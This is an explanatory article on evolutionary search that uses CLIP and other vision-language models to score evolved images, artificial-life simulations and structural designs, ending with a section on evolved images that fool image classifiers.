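# Vision-language models as fitness functions in the search for images and artificial life

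## What does it mean to score an evolving picture with a vision-language model?

In an evolutionary search, a program improves a set of candidates by repeatedly varying them and selecting among them. It scores each candidate with a fitness function and uses the scores to keep some and discard others. For pictures, the score long came from a person at the screen or from a formula applied to the pixels. Since 2021, programmers have also used vision-language models, which are neural networks that learn from images together with text. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021 and which measures how well a picture fits a sentence. Artists and researchers have used such scores to evolve drawings from a written phrase and, more recently, to search for artificial life, meaning computer simulations in which lifelike patterns arise from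 simple parts.

### The evolutionary loop

*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) borrowed two terms from biology: the genotype, the information that codes for an individual, and the phenotype, the individual that results. For a picture, the genotype is usually a list of parameters, which a program called the renderer turns into an image. In one of Sims's experiments, 21 numbers governed how a simulated plant grew and branched. The search renders each candidate, assigns each image a fitness, selects the candidates with higher fitness, copies their parameters with small random changes (mutations), and repeats. Mutation changes the parameters blindly, and only selection takes the picture into account. In Sims's mutation rule, every parameter is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each then has probability $m$ of being changed by a random amount between $-d$ and $d$. Sims suggested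 $m = 0.2$ and $d = 0.4$, far higher than anything in nature.

Fernando, Eslami and colleagues ran this loop at DeepMind for phrases such as "a tiger in the jungle" (*Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, 2021). Their program starts with a population of random genotypes. It picks two, draws a picture from each, scores both pictures against the phrase, and overwrites the lower-scoring genotype with a mutated copy of the other. A run has 100,000 of these tournaments.

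An evolution strategy works on the parameter list as a single point in space and moves that point. Tian and Ha (2021), in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, built pictures from transparent triangles, each described by ten numbers (six for the corners, three for the colour, one for the transparency), so that 50 triangles make a vector $\theta$ of 500 parameters. In its simplest form an evolution strategy draws $n$ random directions $\epsilon_i$, tries a step of size $\sigma$ along each, and records the fitness $F$ of every resulting picture. It then updates

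$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i ,$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the move. Directions that led to fitter pictures get more weight, so $\theta$ tends to drift towards them. Nothing in the formula requires a derivative of $F$ or of the renderer, which is why the method suits drawing programs and simulations that offer none. Tian and Ha used a variant called PGPE, whose cost per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters. CMA-ES, a rival that practitioners often consider stronger, has a cost that grows with the square of that number. The choice of algorithm matters. On a task of copying a given picture with 50 triangles, PGPE reached a fitness of 99.62 per cent and a basic mutate-and-keep algorithm 97.23 per cent, and the basic one did not catch up even with 56 times as many iterations.

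### Goals that resist a formula

A fitness function for copying a given picture is easy to state. It is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the rendered image and the target. With a phrase like "a tiger in the jungle", there is no target image to compare against. The tiger may be on the left or the right, drawn in ink or made of coloured blocks, and two pictures that both fit the phrase may have almost no pixels in common. A hand-written rule that checks for an orange patch, black stripes and green surroundings would also accept an orange deckchair with black stripes on a lawn.

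For decades, therefore, people judged fitness themselves. Sims relied on human choice because he thought a program could not easily measure an image's visual success, and he kept populations to only 20 to 40 to make choosing easier. Visitors to the website Picbreeder picked the images they liked from 15 candidates at a time, with no written objective, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes. People tire after a few generations, according to *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024), so a human judge could not complete a run of 100,000 tournaments. Galanter (2018), in *evoColorBox*, called the artist in the loop a "fitness bottleneck".

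Automatic substitutes existed, but they measured other things. Some artists wrote formulas for visual complexity and hoped that complexity would track beauty. *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* (Krol and McCormack, 2026) recounts earlier tests in which the agreement between such measures and aesthetic judgement varied between datasets, and no measure was best overall. Others evolved images to satisfy a classifier, a network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories. Such a list may contain "tiger", but it has no entry for a tiger in a jungle or for the reversed phrase "jungle in the tiger", both of which Fernando and colleagues tried.

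Models that linked pictures to free text existed before 2021, but they were weak. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, cites a 2017 system that classified 11.5 per cent of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, using only the category names. CLIP, also using only the names, matched ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. With CLIP, a person could type almost any phrase and get a usable score for how well a picture matched it.

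### How CLIP learns to match pictures and texts

CLIP is a dual encoder, with one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both lists have the same length (512 numbers in one common version), so the program can treat an image and a sentence as points in the same space and measure how close they are.

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover as many visual subjects as possible, they looked for texts containing any of 500,000 search terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per term. They first trained a network to write each image's caption word by word, but it learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained. They then trained a model only to match images with their texts, and it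 learned about four times more efficiently than the simpler model.

That matching task works on batches. Take $N$ images and their $N$ texts, embed them all, and compute the similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and text $j$ for every combination. The true pairs lie on the diagonal of the resulting table, where $i = j$. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is for the direction from image to text

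$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} .$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to image $i$'s own text among all the texts in the batch. If that probability is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the image adds nothing to the loss; the smaller the probability, the larger the penalty. A second term does the same from text to image, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two. Training therefore pulls each image towards its own text and pushes it away from the other texts in the batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was pushed away from 32,767 texts.

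The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) notes that CLIP adjusts $\tau$ during training, and that it falls from 0.07 to 0.01. At 0.01, a text that leads another by only 0.05 in similarity is $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as probable. Adding the same constant to every $s_{ij}$ multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss does not change. Training therefore determines which text must have the highest similarity but not how high that similarity must be, which matters for anyone who wants to read the similarities as marks.

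### Cosine similarity, and what 0.3 means

The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}} .$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths cancel, so only direction matters. In *Seeding Diversity into AI Art*, Zammit, Liapis and Yannakakis (2022) use "CLIP score" for the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text.

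Take invented embeddings with three numbers each. Let the text "a tiger in the jungle" have the embedding $t = (1, 2, 2)$, whose length is 3. Candidate A has $(6, -2, 3)$ and candidate B has $(6, 2, -3)$, both of length 7. Then

$$\cos(A,t) = \frac{6 - 4 + 6}{7 \times 3} = \frac{8}{21} \approx 0.38, \qquad \cos(B,t) = \frac{6 + 4 - 6}{7 \times 3} = \frac{4}{21} \approx 0.19 .$$

In a tournament, A survives and a mutated copy of A replaces B. The scores do not show that A is 38 per cent of a tiger, or twice as good as B.

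Real scores lie in the same low range even when a person would call the match perfect. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a dual encoder with CLIP's loss and found an average cosine of 0.33 between photographs and their own captions in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs captioned by people. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean of 0.30 for CLIP itself. Of some 567,000 pairs, 87 per cent scored between 0.25 and 0.35, and only eight scored 0.45 or more. The main cause is the modality gap, the tendency of dual encoders to place images and texts in separate regions of the shared space.

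People who use the score have had to choose their own scale for it. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) found values from roughly 0 to 0.4, none of them negative, and multiplied them by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 then becomes 0.75, which looks much more like success, but the rankings don't change. *LAION-400M* (2021), a training collection, discarded web images whose similarity to their text fell below 0.3, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. If its version of CLIP scores on the same scale as the one in *Modest-Align*, about 43 per cent of COCO's captions would fail that test, although people wrote each caption for its photograph.

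The score has better evidence behind it as a way of ranking. Hessel and colleagues used CLIP to score two captions for the same photograph, one correct and one with a single noun swapped (such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle"), and the correct caption scored higher 87 per cent of the time. When people had written both captions but one belonged to a different picture, the figure was 99 per cent. When both captions were correct, the one most people preferred scored higher only 56.5 per cent of the time, little better than chance. So the score distinguishes a match from a mismatch far more reliably than it distinguishes a good match from a better one. These tests also compared different captions for one photograph, whereas an evolutionary search compares different pictures against one text, and most of those pictures look nothing like photographs.

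### Other ways to get a number from a model

A program can also compare an image with other images instead of a text. It can give a high fitness to an image that lies far from all earlier images from the same process. Or it can compare an image with the other candidates in the population, so that selection favours a varied collection. In the example above, the cosine between A and B is $23/49$, about 0.47, and a search for variety would look for pairs with a lower value.

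| What the program compares | When fitness is high | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | The two embeddings are close | A phrase |
| Image and earlier images | The nearest earlier image is far away | No description of the result |
| Image and other candidates | The nearest other candidate is far away | No description of the result |

Searches can combine these. Zammit and colleagues measured quality by the CLIP score and novelty by the average distance from a picture to its 15 nearest neighbours among current and past candidates. They tried two distances, one based on pixel colours and the other on an image classifier's embeddings. The choice of distance affects which pictures count as new. With the colour distance, a repainted copy of the same scene can count.

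Comparing images with images also relies on similarities that CLIP was not directly trained on. Its loss only compares images with texts, and *Cross the Gap* (2025) objects that this leaves similarities within one kind of input unconstrained. For example, two images that both have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the same sentence can have any cosine similarity with each other from −0.82 to 1. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the aim of training as giving similar embeddings to images with similar descriptions. Photographs of similar things do tend to have similar embeddings in practice, but the loss does not guarantee it.

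Unlike these methods, a generative vision-language model takes images and text and answers in words, so the program has to convert an answer into a fitness score rather than compute a distance. Krol and McCormack gave Qwen3-VL, an openly available generative model, two abstract line drawings at a time with an artist's instructions and asked which was better. They then converted the wins and losses into a ranking with a rating system made for competitive games. They also ran the same evolutionary loop with a CLIP-based score that compares each image with two opposite phrases, such as "good picture" and "bad picture". The two methods agreed with the artist's ranking about equally well. The generative model gave the artist more control, because instructions can contain rules and exceptions, but it required far more computation. A population of 26 drawings needs 26 CLIP-based scores, or up to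 325 pairwise comparisons with the generative model.

A generative model can also set the search's target instead of judging the results. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 proposes the next target phrase, and CLIP does the scoring.

### Artificial life

Artificial life is the study of life through artificial systems, mostly computer simulations. Christopher Langton named the field in 1987 and gave it the aim of studying life as it could be as well as life as it is. A typical simulation has many simple parts that follow local rules. In Conway's Game of Life, the parts are the cells of a grid, which switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In Boids, they are bird-like objects that steer by their nearest companions and form flocks. Lenia replaces the Game of Life's on-off cells with continuous values and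 produces soft, gliding shapes that look like microbes. Researchers call a family of simulations that differ in their rules or starting states a substrate. A simulation's behaviour is very hard to predict from its rules, so people have mostly found the interesting ones by trial and error. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that formulas for complexity or "lifeness" have not helped much because they almost always miss part of what people mean by those words. The paper's system, ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), from MIT, Sakana AI and others, treats a simulation's rules as the parameters and its display as the renderer. It scores the pictures by all the comparisons in the table above: with a phrase, with earlier frames of the same simulation, and with other simulations.

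### The goal and the number

In each of these searches, a person has a goal, usually expressed in words, but the program selects only for a numerical score. Features the person never wanted will spread through the population if they raise the score, and qualities the person took for granted will disappear if the score doesn't depend on them. This is a harsher test of the score than the ones Hessel and colleagues ran. They used captions that nobody had optimized for CLIP, whereas 100,000 tournaments will find the pictures that score highest, including those whose high scores are wrong. When Fernando and colleagues let their search set individual pixels, it produced images that scored highly but looked nothing like what the phrase described.

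The person doesn't make all the artistic choices, even when the result is recognisable. Fernando and colleagues point out that the person picks the phrase and the drawing method, while the scoring network largely determines how a tiger or a self-portrait should look, and its scores come with no explanation.

Barber, Henry and Haile (2026), in *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints*, describe a case where the part of the goal missing from the CLIP score can be measured. They optimised designs for load-bearing towers from prompts such as "Eiffel tower, dark black outline", using gradients instead of evolution but maximising the same CLIP score. When they used that score alone, the designs showed the features in the prompt, but they had pieces of material floating in mid-air and deformed under load orders of magnitude more than designs optimised for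 stiffness. The stiff designs were plain solid supports that resembled no particular tower and scored low with CLIP. People who ask for a tower expect it to stand up, but a picture can match the prompt without showing a structure that would. The team got towers that both matched the prompt and held up under load only after they added a physics simulator and made its measurement part of the objective.

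## How have images been evolved to match a sentence?

Barber and colleagues could correct the CLIP score with a second measurement because engineers know how to compute a tower's stiffness, but no such measurement exists for a picture of a tiger in a jungle. People searching for such a picture control the result mainly through their choice of renderer, since the search can only find pictures that the renderer can draw. The projects that followed CLIP's release therefore differ most in whether they evolve strokes, triangles, solid shapes, or the input to a neural network that already makes realistic images.

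### A grammar of strokes

Fernando and colleagues tried several renderers and preferred those that let evolution reach a high score quickly. Smooth closed outlines filled with colour did well, better than tangram-like tiles on a grid. Their final system evolves a set of drawing instructions instead of the drawing itself.

Each genotype consists of an input string and the weights of several LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent neural network, which produces a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The string is a list of vectors of ten numbers each, and it has between 10 and 100 vectors at the start of a run. In the simpler version of the system, each vector produces one stroke. Its first two numbers place the stroke on the canvas, the third sets how many lines the stroke contains, the fourth selects the LSTM that will draw it, and the fifth makes it opaque or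 transparent. The other five are inputs to the LSTM with no fixed meaning, so evolution can put them to any use. The LSTM then runs for one step per line, and at each step it outputs 16 numbers that set the line's ends, colour, thickness and other properties.

The final version adds a level. A top-level LSTM expands each vector of the string into a series of intermediate vectors, and a lower-level LSTM expands each of those into a stroke, so one top-level vector describes a whole object. Either level can set a stroke's position, which separates an object's appearance from its position. A single mutation can therefore move a whole object, and the same object can recur across the canvas, which made the system good at drawing "a flock of birds". Mutations can also add or remove lines, strokes and objects.

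For the scorer, the team trained a dual encoder on the ALIGN data, 1.8 billion captioned web images with very little filtering. The encoder scores pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, and its text network takes word order into account, so "a tiger in the jungle" and "Jungle in the Tiger" have different embeddings. Because the 100,000 tournaments ran in parallel, short genotypes finished sooner and were copied more often than longer ones with the same fitness. This favoured simpler drawings, although no explicit rule did so.

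Within a run, the population quickly converged on a few designs, which later mutations refined. Repeated runs with the same phrase converged on different depictions, which the team calls visual attractors. Fernando, who also paints and makes prints, kept all 16 consecutive runs of "Jungle in the Tiger" and was pleased by how much they differed. The score evidently has many peaks for one phrase, and the one a run reaches depends on chance. The team also removed marks one by one from a picture of an apple to see which ones the score depended on. The stem and the red top mattered most, along with two purple marks that had no obvious connection to apples.

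The authors acknowledge that their system "can only rehash existing representational conventions". The scorer learned from pictures that people had already made and captioned, so it rewards the ways of depicting things found in those pictures. Most of the faces evolved for "self-portrait", for example, were of white men. The authors also imagine retraining the dual encoder on the system's own output, and expect that it would degenerate into a few common images rather than arrive at a new convention such as the map. Nobody ran this experiment, so the prediction is a conjecture. It is harder to dispute that the system is limited to existing conventions, because a fixed scorer cannot reward a convention that it cannot match to the phrase. The authors argue that to invent one, a system would have to learn from what people do when they see its pictures. They do allow for novelty of style, such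 as a new way of shading or of suggesting a face with few marks.

### Fifty triangles

Tian and Ha evolved the triangles' parameters directly, without a drawing network. They paired PGPE with ClipUp, an optimiser designed to turn PGPE's estimates into steps. For a text prompt they used 50 triangles and 2,000 steps, which was enough for the picture to settle; they used 10,000 steps to copy a given image. They capped each triangle's opacity at 10 per cent so that triangles in front could not hide those behind, drew the triangles over random noise, and averaged the score over randomly cropped copies of the picture.

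The prompts ranged from the single word "Self" to a sentence with the street address of Google's headquarters. "Walt Disney Land" produced castle shapes. As with the stroke grammar, separate runs of the same prompt gave clearly different pictures. The authors consider this an advantage because an artist can choose among them.

More triangles did not always help. When the task was to copy an image, every increase up to 200 triangles improved the fitness. With text, 200 triangles gave a better result for the headquarters prompt but a poor one for "A picture of Tokyo", and the authors suspect that too many overlapping triangles are hard to arrange. Adding triangles cannot lower the best attainable score, because the spare ones can become fully transparent. Either the search failed to find a good arrangement in 2,000 steps, or it found one that scored well but looked bad. We can't tell which,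 because the results were compared by eye.

Tian and Ha also rebuilt their system around nvdiffrast, a renderer that lets a program compute gradients, which measure how much the fitness would change with each parameter. When copying an image with 200 triangles, the evolution strategy reached a slightly higher fitness than gradient descent. They found that both methods also produced pictures that fitted a text prompt, but the evolved ones had clearer shapes and sharper boundaries. They describe their gradient version as only "reasonably working" and say that combining a renderer's gradients with CLIP's usually takes a study of its own. The test shows that evolution can compete with gradient descent when a picture has 2,000 parameters, but it is too small to show that evolution is better.

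### Shapes in three dimensions

A picture can also be one view of a solid object. Chu (2021), in *Evolving Evocative 2D Views of Generated 3D Objects*, built objects from the superformula, an equation for the outline of many natural and abstract shapes. It gives the distance $r$ from the centre to the outline at each angle $\varphi$:

$$r(\varphi) = \left(\left|\frac{\cos(m\varphi/4)}{a}\right|^{n_2} + \left|\frac{\sin(m\varphi/4)}{b}\right|^{n_3}\right)^{-1/n_1} .$$

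With $a = b = 1$ and $n_2 = n_3 = 2$, the terms in the bracket add up to 1 at every angle and the outline is a circle. Other exponents pinch or flatten the outline, and $m$ controls how many lobes it has. Two such outlines, one for each direction of rotation, define a closed surface with 12 parameters. Three more parameters set the viewing angle.

A genetic algorithm with a population of 40 evolved all 15 numbers together, and CLIP scored the rendered view against phrases such as "elephant's head" and "record player". The target was often clear only from a very specific angle. Chu wanted this effect and had modeled the work on anamorphic art, in which an image appears only from the right viewpoint. The effect also follows from the fitness function, which scored only one view of the object. In *Evolution, open-endedness, and the bitter lesson*, Chu describes the work as a weekend project and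 shows abstract shapes from a variant that selected for novelty instead of the CLIP score.

Tian (2023), in *Evolving Three Dimension (3D) Abstract Art*, evolved 3D scenes to match prompts from four sides. Each scene was a cube containing semi-transparent triangles, each with 13 parameters (nine for the corners, four for colour and transparency). The program rendered the four views by tracing simulated rays of light, and the fitness was the average match between the views and their prompts. When two opposite cameras had the prompt "Walt Disney World" and the other two "an annoyed cat", one arrangement of triangles matched both prompts. Tian used CMA-ES, which added little to the running time here because ray tracing was already slow. Each run had 1,200 steps with a population of 128, or 153,600 scenes and more than 600,000 rendered views.

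### Searching inside an image generator

Strokes and triangles produce abstract pictures. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can serve as the renderer to produce images closer to photographs. Its generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. After training, the generator turns any suitable list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Evolution can use this vector as the genotype.

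*Generating images from caption and vice versa* (Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini, 2021), which appeared within weeks of CLIP's release, used a genetic algorithm that ran for 500 generations and took five to ten minutes per caption. With the generators that came with discriminators, which were versions of Nvidia's StyleGAN2, the search aimed for both a high CLIP score and an image that the discriminator rated as real. The algorithm, NSGA-II, handles two objectives by favouring candidates that no other candidate beats on both.

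Galatolo and two colleagues judged the results by eye. A generator trained on faces produced convincing faces. For the caption "the face of a blonde girl with glasses", the best result from a generator trained on churches was a building with two windows that resembled a pair of glasses. For "a blue car in the snow", and without the discriminator, the face generator produced a man in a blue sweater in the snow. The image matched the colour and the setting, but the generator could not draw a car. Galatolo and colleagues also reversed the procedure, evolving the input of GPT-2, a text generator, to describe photographs. The winning caption for a photograph of a dog lying on the ground described a dog "that has a high fatality rate".

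A generator is confined to its training domain only while the search stays among latent vectors like those used in training. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) reports that a search in StyleGAN's latent space can drift away from such vectors and find unrealistic images with high CLIP scores. Searching this space with CLIP is a standard test for quality-diversity algorithms, which look for a collection of candidates that score well and differ from one another. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) used the test with the prompt "Elon Musk with short hair." It reports that CLIP rated two images, hand-picked from the intermediate results, below the final ones, and takes this as a sign that the search had overfitted to CLIP. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) still uses the test, with the prompt "A photo of a detective from a noir film" and latent vectors of 9,216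 numbers. It also uses CLIP to measure how the images differ, by comparing each image with seven pairs of opposite descriptions.

Zammit and colleagues wanted variety for artistic reasons. They argued that guiding a generator only with CLIP pushes it towards typical images and provides no measure of how the images differ from one another. For each of five prompts, they started with 50 random images and improved them over 600 gradient steps, using a generator trained on 81,444 artworks. After steps 100, 200, 300 and 400, they paused to run 50 generations of divergent evolution, which selects for difference. They selected images for both their novelty and the share of their 15 nearest neighbours that they beat on CLIP score, so an unusual image could survive if it scored well compared with similar ones.

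Each evolutionary phase raised diversity, by 43 per cent under the colour distance and 25 per cent under the classifier's, but lowered the CLIP score by 12 and 21 per cent respectively. The gradient steps that followed restored the score and removed most of the variety. The version that selected for differences in colour ended up 6.3 per cent more diverse in colour than uninterrupted gradient descent, but 11.5 per cent less diverse by the classifier's measure. The version that selected for distance between classifier embeddings ended up less diverse on both measures, including its own. The final CLIP scores were slightly higher on average, by 1.5 and 0.7 per cent. The authors admit that a person would not easily see the gains in variety. The order of operations probably mattered a great deal, because gradient steps towards a single phrase came last. The authors suggest stopping them earlier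 or adding evolution sooner.

### Style from the renderer, content from the scorer

These projects used similar scorers but produced very different-looking pictures. Fernando and colleagues explain that the style comes from what the generating process can easily produce, and the content from what the dual encoder scores highly. Tian and Ha propose the same for all CLIP-guided art and attribute the style to the "painter".

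*CLIP-CLOP* (Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that makes collages from image patches chosen by an artist. The team ran the prompt "Alan Turing in stained glass" with 100 pictures of animals, 200 fragments of a broken plate, 1,000 strokes in the drawing program CLIPDraw, and a diffusion model steered by CLIP. Each gave a portrait with its own texture. CLIPDraw had to build up the look of glass from strokes, while the plate fragments already had edges and shadows. The artist's main decision was therefore which patches to use, and the team deliberately left that choice to a person.

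The scorer and the search method also affect the style. When the prompt includes a phrase such as "in stained glass", the scorer gives higher scores to images in that style. Fernando suspected that Henri Rousseau's paintings strongly influenced which images scored well for "Tiger in the Jungle". Tian and Ha's triangles looked different under evolution and under gradient descent. Still, changing the renderer gives an artist the most predictable control, because the renderer rules out some pictures before any are scored.

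### When evolution is preferred to gradients

CLIP's image network is differentiable, so a program can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score. If the renderer is also differentiable, one pass can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change all the parameters. An evolutionary search has to find that direction by drawing and scoring many variants. Artists soon favoured gradients where they were available. Smith and Colton (2021) observed in *CLIP-Guided GAN Image Generation* that gradients seemed the most successful of the methods people had tried for searching a GAN's latent space.

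Evolution is useful when gradients can't be traced from the score back to the parameters being adjusted. Chu chose it because the program that drew the shapes gave no gradients. *ZapGPT* (2025) applies it to simulated cells, where a network turns a written instruction into a field of forces that moves the cells. A generative vision-language model describes the final picture and rates how well it fits the instruction from 0 to 1. An evolution strategy adjusts the network's weights because the simulator is not differentiable and the rating comes only at the end.

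Sometimes only part of the task lacks a gradient. In the collage system of Mirowski and colleagues, gradients can move, rotate and recolour the patches, but they cannot swap a picture of a leaf for a more suitable picture of a crab. Every 100 gradient steps, the program therefore compares two collages from a population of two to ten and replaces the worse with a mutated copy of the better, which may contain a different patch. Using gradients also changed how the collages look. A patch receives no gradient where an opaque one covers it, so the team had to use a weighted blend where patches overlap. A purely evolutionary search could have used opaque patches.

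### What diffusion models changed

Within about a year, diffusion models made this kind of search unnecessary for everyday use. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Training on captioned pictures lets text guide each step, so a person can type a phrase and get an image without any search. In 2022, Mirowski and colleagues wrote that such models avoided the long loop of CLIP evaluations and made better images considerably faster.

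Evolution then found a place inside the new models. The same prompt gives a different image for each initial noise, and some fit better than others, so the noise can serve as the genotype. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, mutate a noise vector $x$ as follows:

$$x_{\text{child}} = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;x_{\text{parent}} + \beta\,\epsilon ,$$

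where $\epsilon$ is fresh noise and $\beta$ sets the size of the change. The two weights are chosen so that the child has the same variance as the parent, $(1-\beta^2) + \beta^2 = 1$. The child is then still the kind of noise that the model expects, which guards against the drift that spoiled images in StyleGAN's latent space. The method also mutates half-finished images at later steps, which saves the cost of starting again from pure noise.

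*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) compared evolution with random sampling on 200 test prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each evolutionary run had 15 steps with 16 candidates. The CLIP scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. Random sampling with the same budget, 240 images per prompt, gave an average best score of 37.1, and the strongest evolutionary algorithm reached 38.8. The median image in the best population improved more, from 32.9 to 36.5. Evolution therefore helps most when someone wants many good images. A person who needs only one can get a score nearly as high by generating a few hundred images and keeping the best. The evolutionary methods also used 55 to 76 per cent less memory than a method that optimises the noise by gradients, and they scored higher in short runs, though Jajal and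 colleagues acknowledge that the gradient method does better given enough time.

Both teams also found that selecting for one score could produce images with shortcomings the score did not measure. When Jajal and colleagues selected for small image files instead of CLIP scores, the most successful algorithm reduced the average best file to about 18 kilobytes, compared with 67 for random sampling, but many of its images lacked important things named in the prompt. When He and colleagues selected for the CLIP score, a separate measure of aesthetic quality declined, though less than under a rival search method.

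The prompt can evolve too. Given a target image, *PromptEvolver* (2026) searches for a description from which an image model will recreate it. A generative vision-language model writes the first prompts, and a genetic algorithm varies them and keeps those whose images come closest to the target.

### Designs that must carry a load

Diffusion models have not replaced scored search where the result has to do something that a picture cannot show. The towers of Barber and colleagues are one such case. Their program divides the design into a grid of cells, each with a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), and minimises

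$$\mathcal{L} = c + \beta_1 m - \beta_2 v .$$

Here $c$ is the compliance, which measures how much the structure deforms under its load, $m$ is the deviation from a target amount of material, and $v$ is the CLIP score. The team set the weights by trial and error. For the tower, $\beta_2$ was 100, so a gain of 0.05 in CLIP score could offset 5 extra units of compliance.

Two further devices stop features that are impossible to construct from raising the CLIP score. A steep function pushes each density towards 0 or 1, because intermediate densities, which appear as grey shading, can improve the picture but cannot be built. Before CLIP scores the image, the program also blanks out every cell that carries no load, such as floating decoration, so CLIP compares the prompt only with the load-bearing structure.

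The text could then influence how a structure carried its load as well as how it looked. For a suspended bridge and a hoop, the team made 30 designs for each of three prompts, which named a large triangle, hexagon or arch. The designs used those shapes as supports. On the hoop, the triangle and arch designs overlapped in stiffness with designs optimised for physics alone. The team suggests that a prompt may sometimes move the search away from a mediocre design where it would otherwise have stayed.

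They also 3D-printed three copies of each beam design and bent them. Under a given force, a beam from the prompt "honeycomb, many hexagons" deformed about 13 per cent more than the one designed for stiffness alone, and a beam with a large arch deformed about 19 per cent more. The simulation had predicted a gap of only 2 per cent for the arch. They suspect the cause was small printing flaws in the fine details, which the simulation did not include. Their method relies on gradients throughout, so they propose a genetic algorithm for design tasks whose simulators don't provide them, such as soft robots.

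## Why do some high-scoring images show nothing a person recognises?

The towers that Barber and colleagues designed with CLIP alone could not carry a load, but people could still see what they depicted. Other searches raise the score without the subject appearing, usually because they produce an adversarial texture, a pattern that a model scores highly for a category or a text although people see no sign of either in it. Researchers found the same problem in image classifiers six years before CLIP's release.

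### Static with 99 per cent confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to score highly on AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. An image's fitness for a category was the probability the network assigned to that category. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, stored the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 categories. At each step it mutated a copy of one stored image, and the copy replaced the stored image in every category where it scored higher.

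The team tried two renderers. One set each pixel independently, which takes 196,608 numbers for a 256 by 256 picture. The other was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A CPPN builds the picture from functions such as sines and Gaussians, so its images tend to be symmetrical and repeat motifs. Visitors to Picbreeder had used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures, and AlexNet's top label for a picture was often related to the name its breeder gave it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore hoped that automatic selection would produce recognisable images too.

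After 5,000 generations, the CPPN images had a median confidence of 88.11 per cent, similar to that for real photographs, but a person could not have guessed the category from most of them. The pixel images had a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent even after 20,000 generations, although for 45 categories the search found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. For a simpler network that classifies handwritten digits, evolving the pixels took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as each digit with 99.99 per cent confidence.

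People who knew the category could often see which features explained the network's confidence. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. To score highly, an image needs only the features that distinguish its category from the other 999 and can omit the rest of the object. Many of the images repeated one motif. When the team removed some copies, the confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that the network responded to parts more than to their arrangement.

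Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation concerns what a classifier learns. The probability of an image $x$ and a category $y$ occurring together is

$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x) .$$

A classifier learns only the probability of a category given an image. It doesn't learn $p(x)$, how likely such an image is to occur, so it can't lower an image's score for being unlike any photograph. Its probabilities across the categories must add up to 1 even when the image is pure static. CLIP's contrastive loss similarly compares texts for images from the internet, and no part of it lowers the score of an image unlike any of those images.

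The fault occurred in more than one network. The team trained two copies of the same design from different random starting weights. The copies gave the same top label to about 64 per cent of the ImageNet images evolved for one of them, but both were at least 99 per cent confident for only 6 per cent of those images. When the team averaged the confidence of three different networks, 4,000 generations of evolution still produced fooling images for 231 categories with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent.

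Retraining the networks on fooling images had mixed results. The team retrained the digit network with its fooling images as an eleventh category, then evolved new ones. After 15 rounds of this, evolution was still finding images that fooled the network. With ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new category. It had apparently learned what CPPN images look like in general, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle images from a different renderer.

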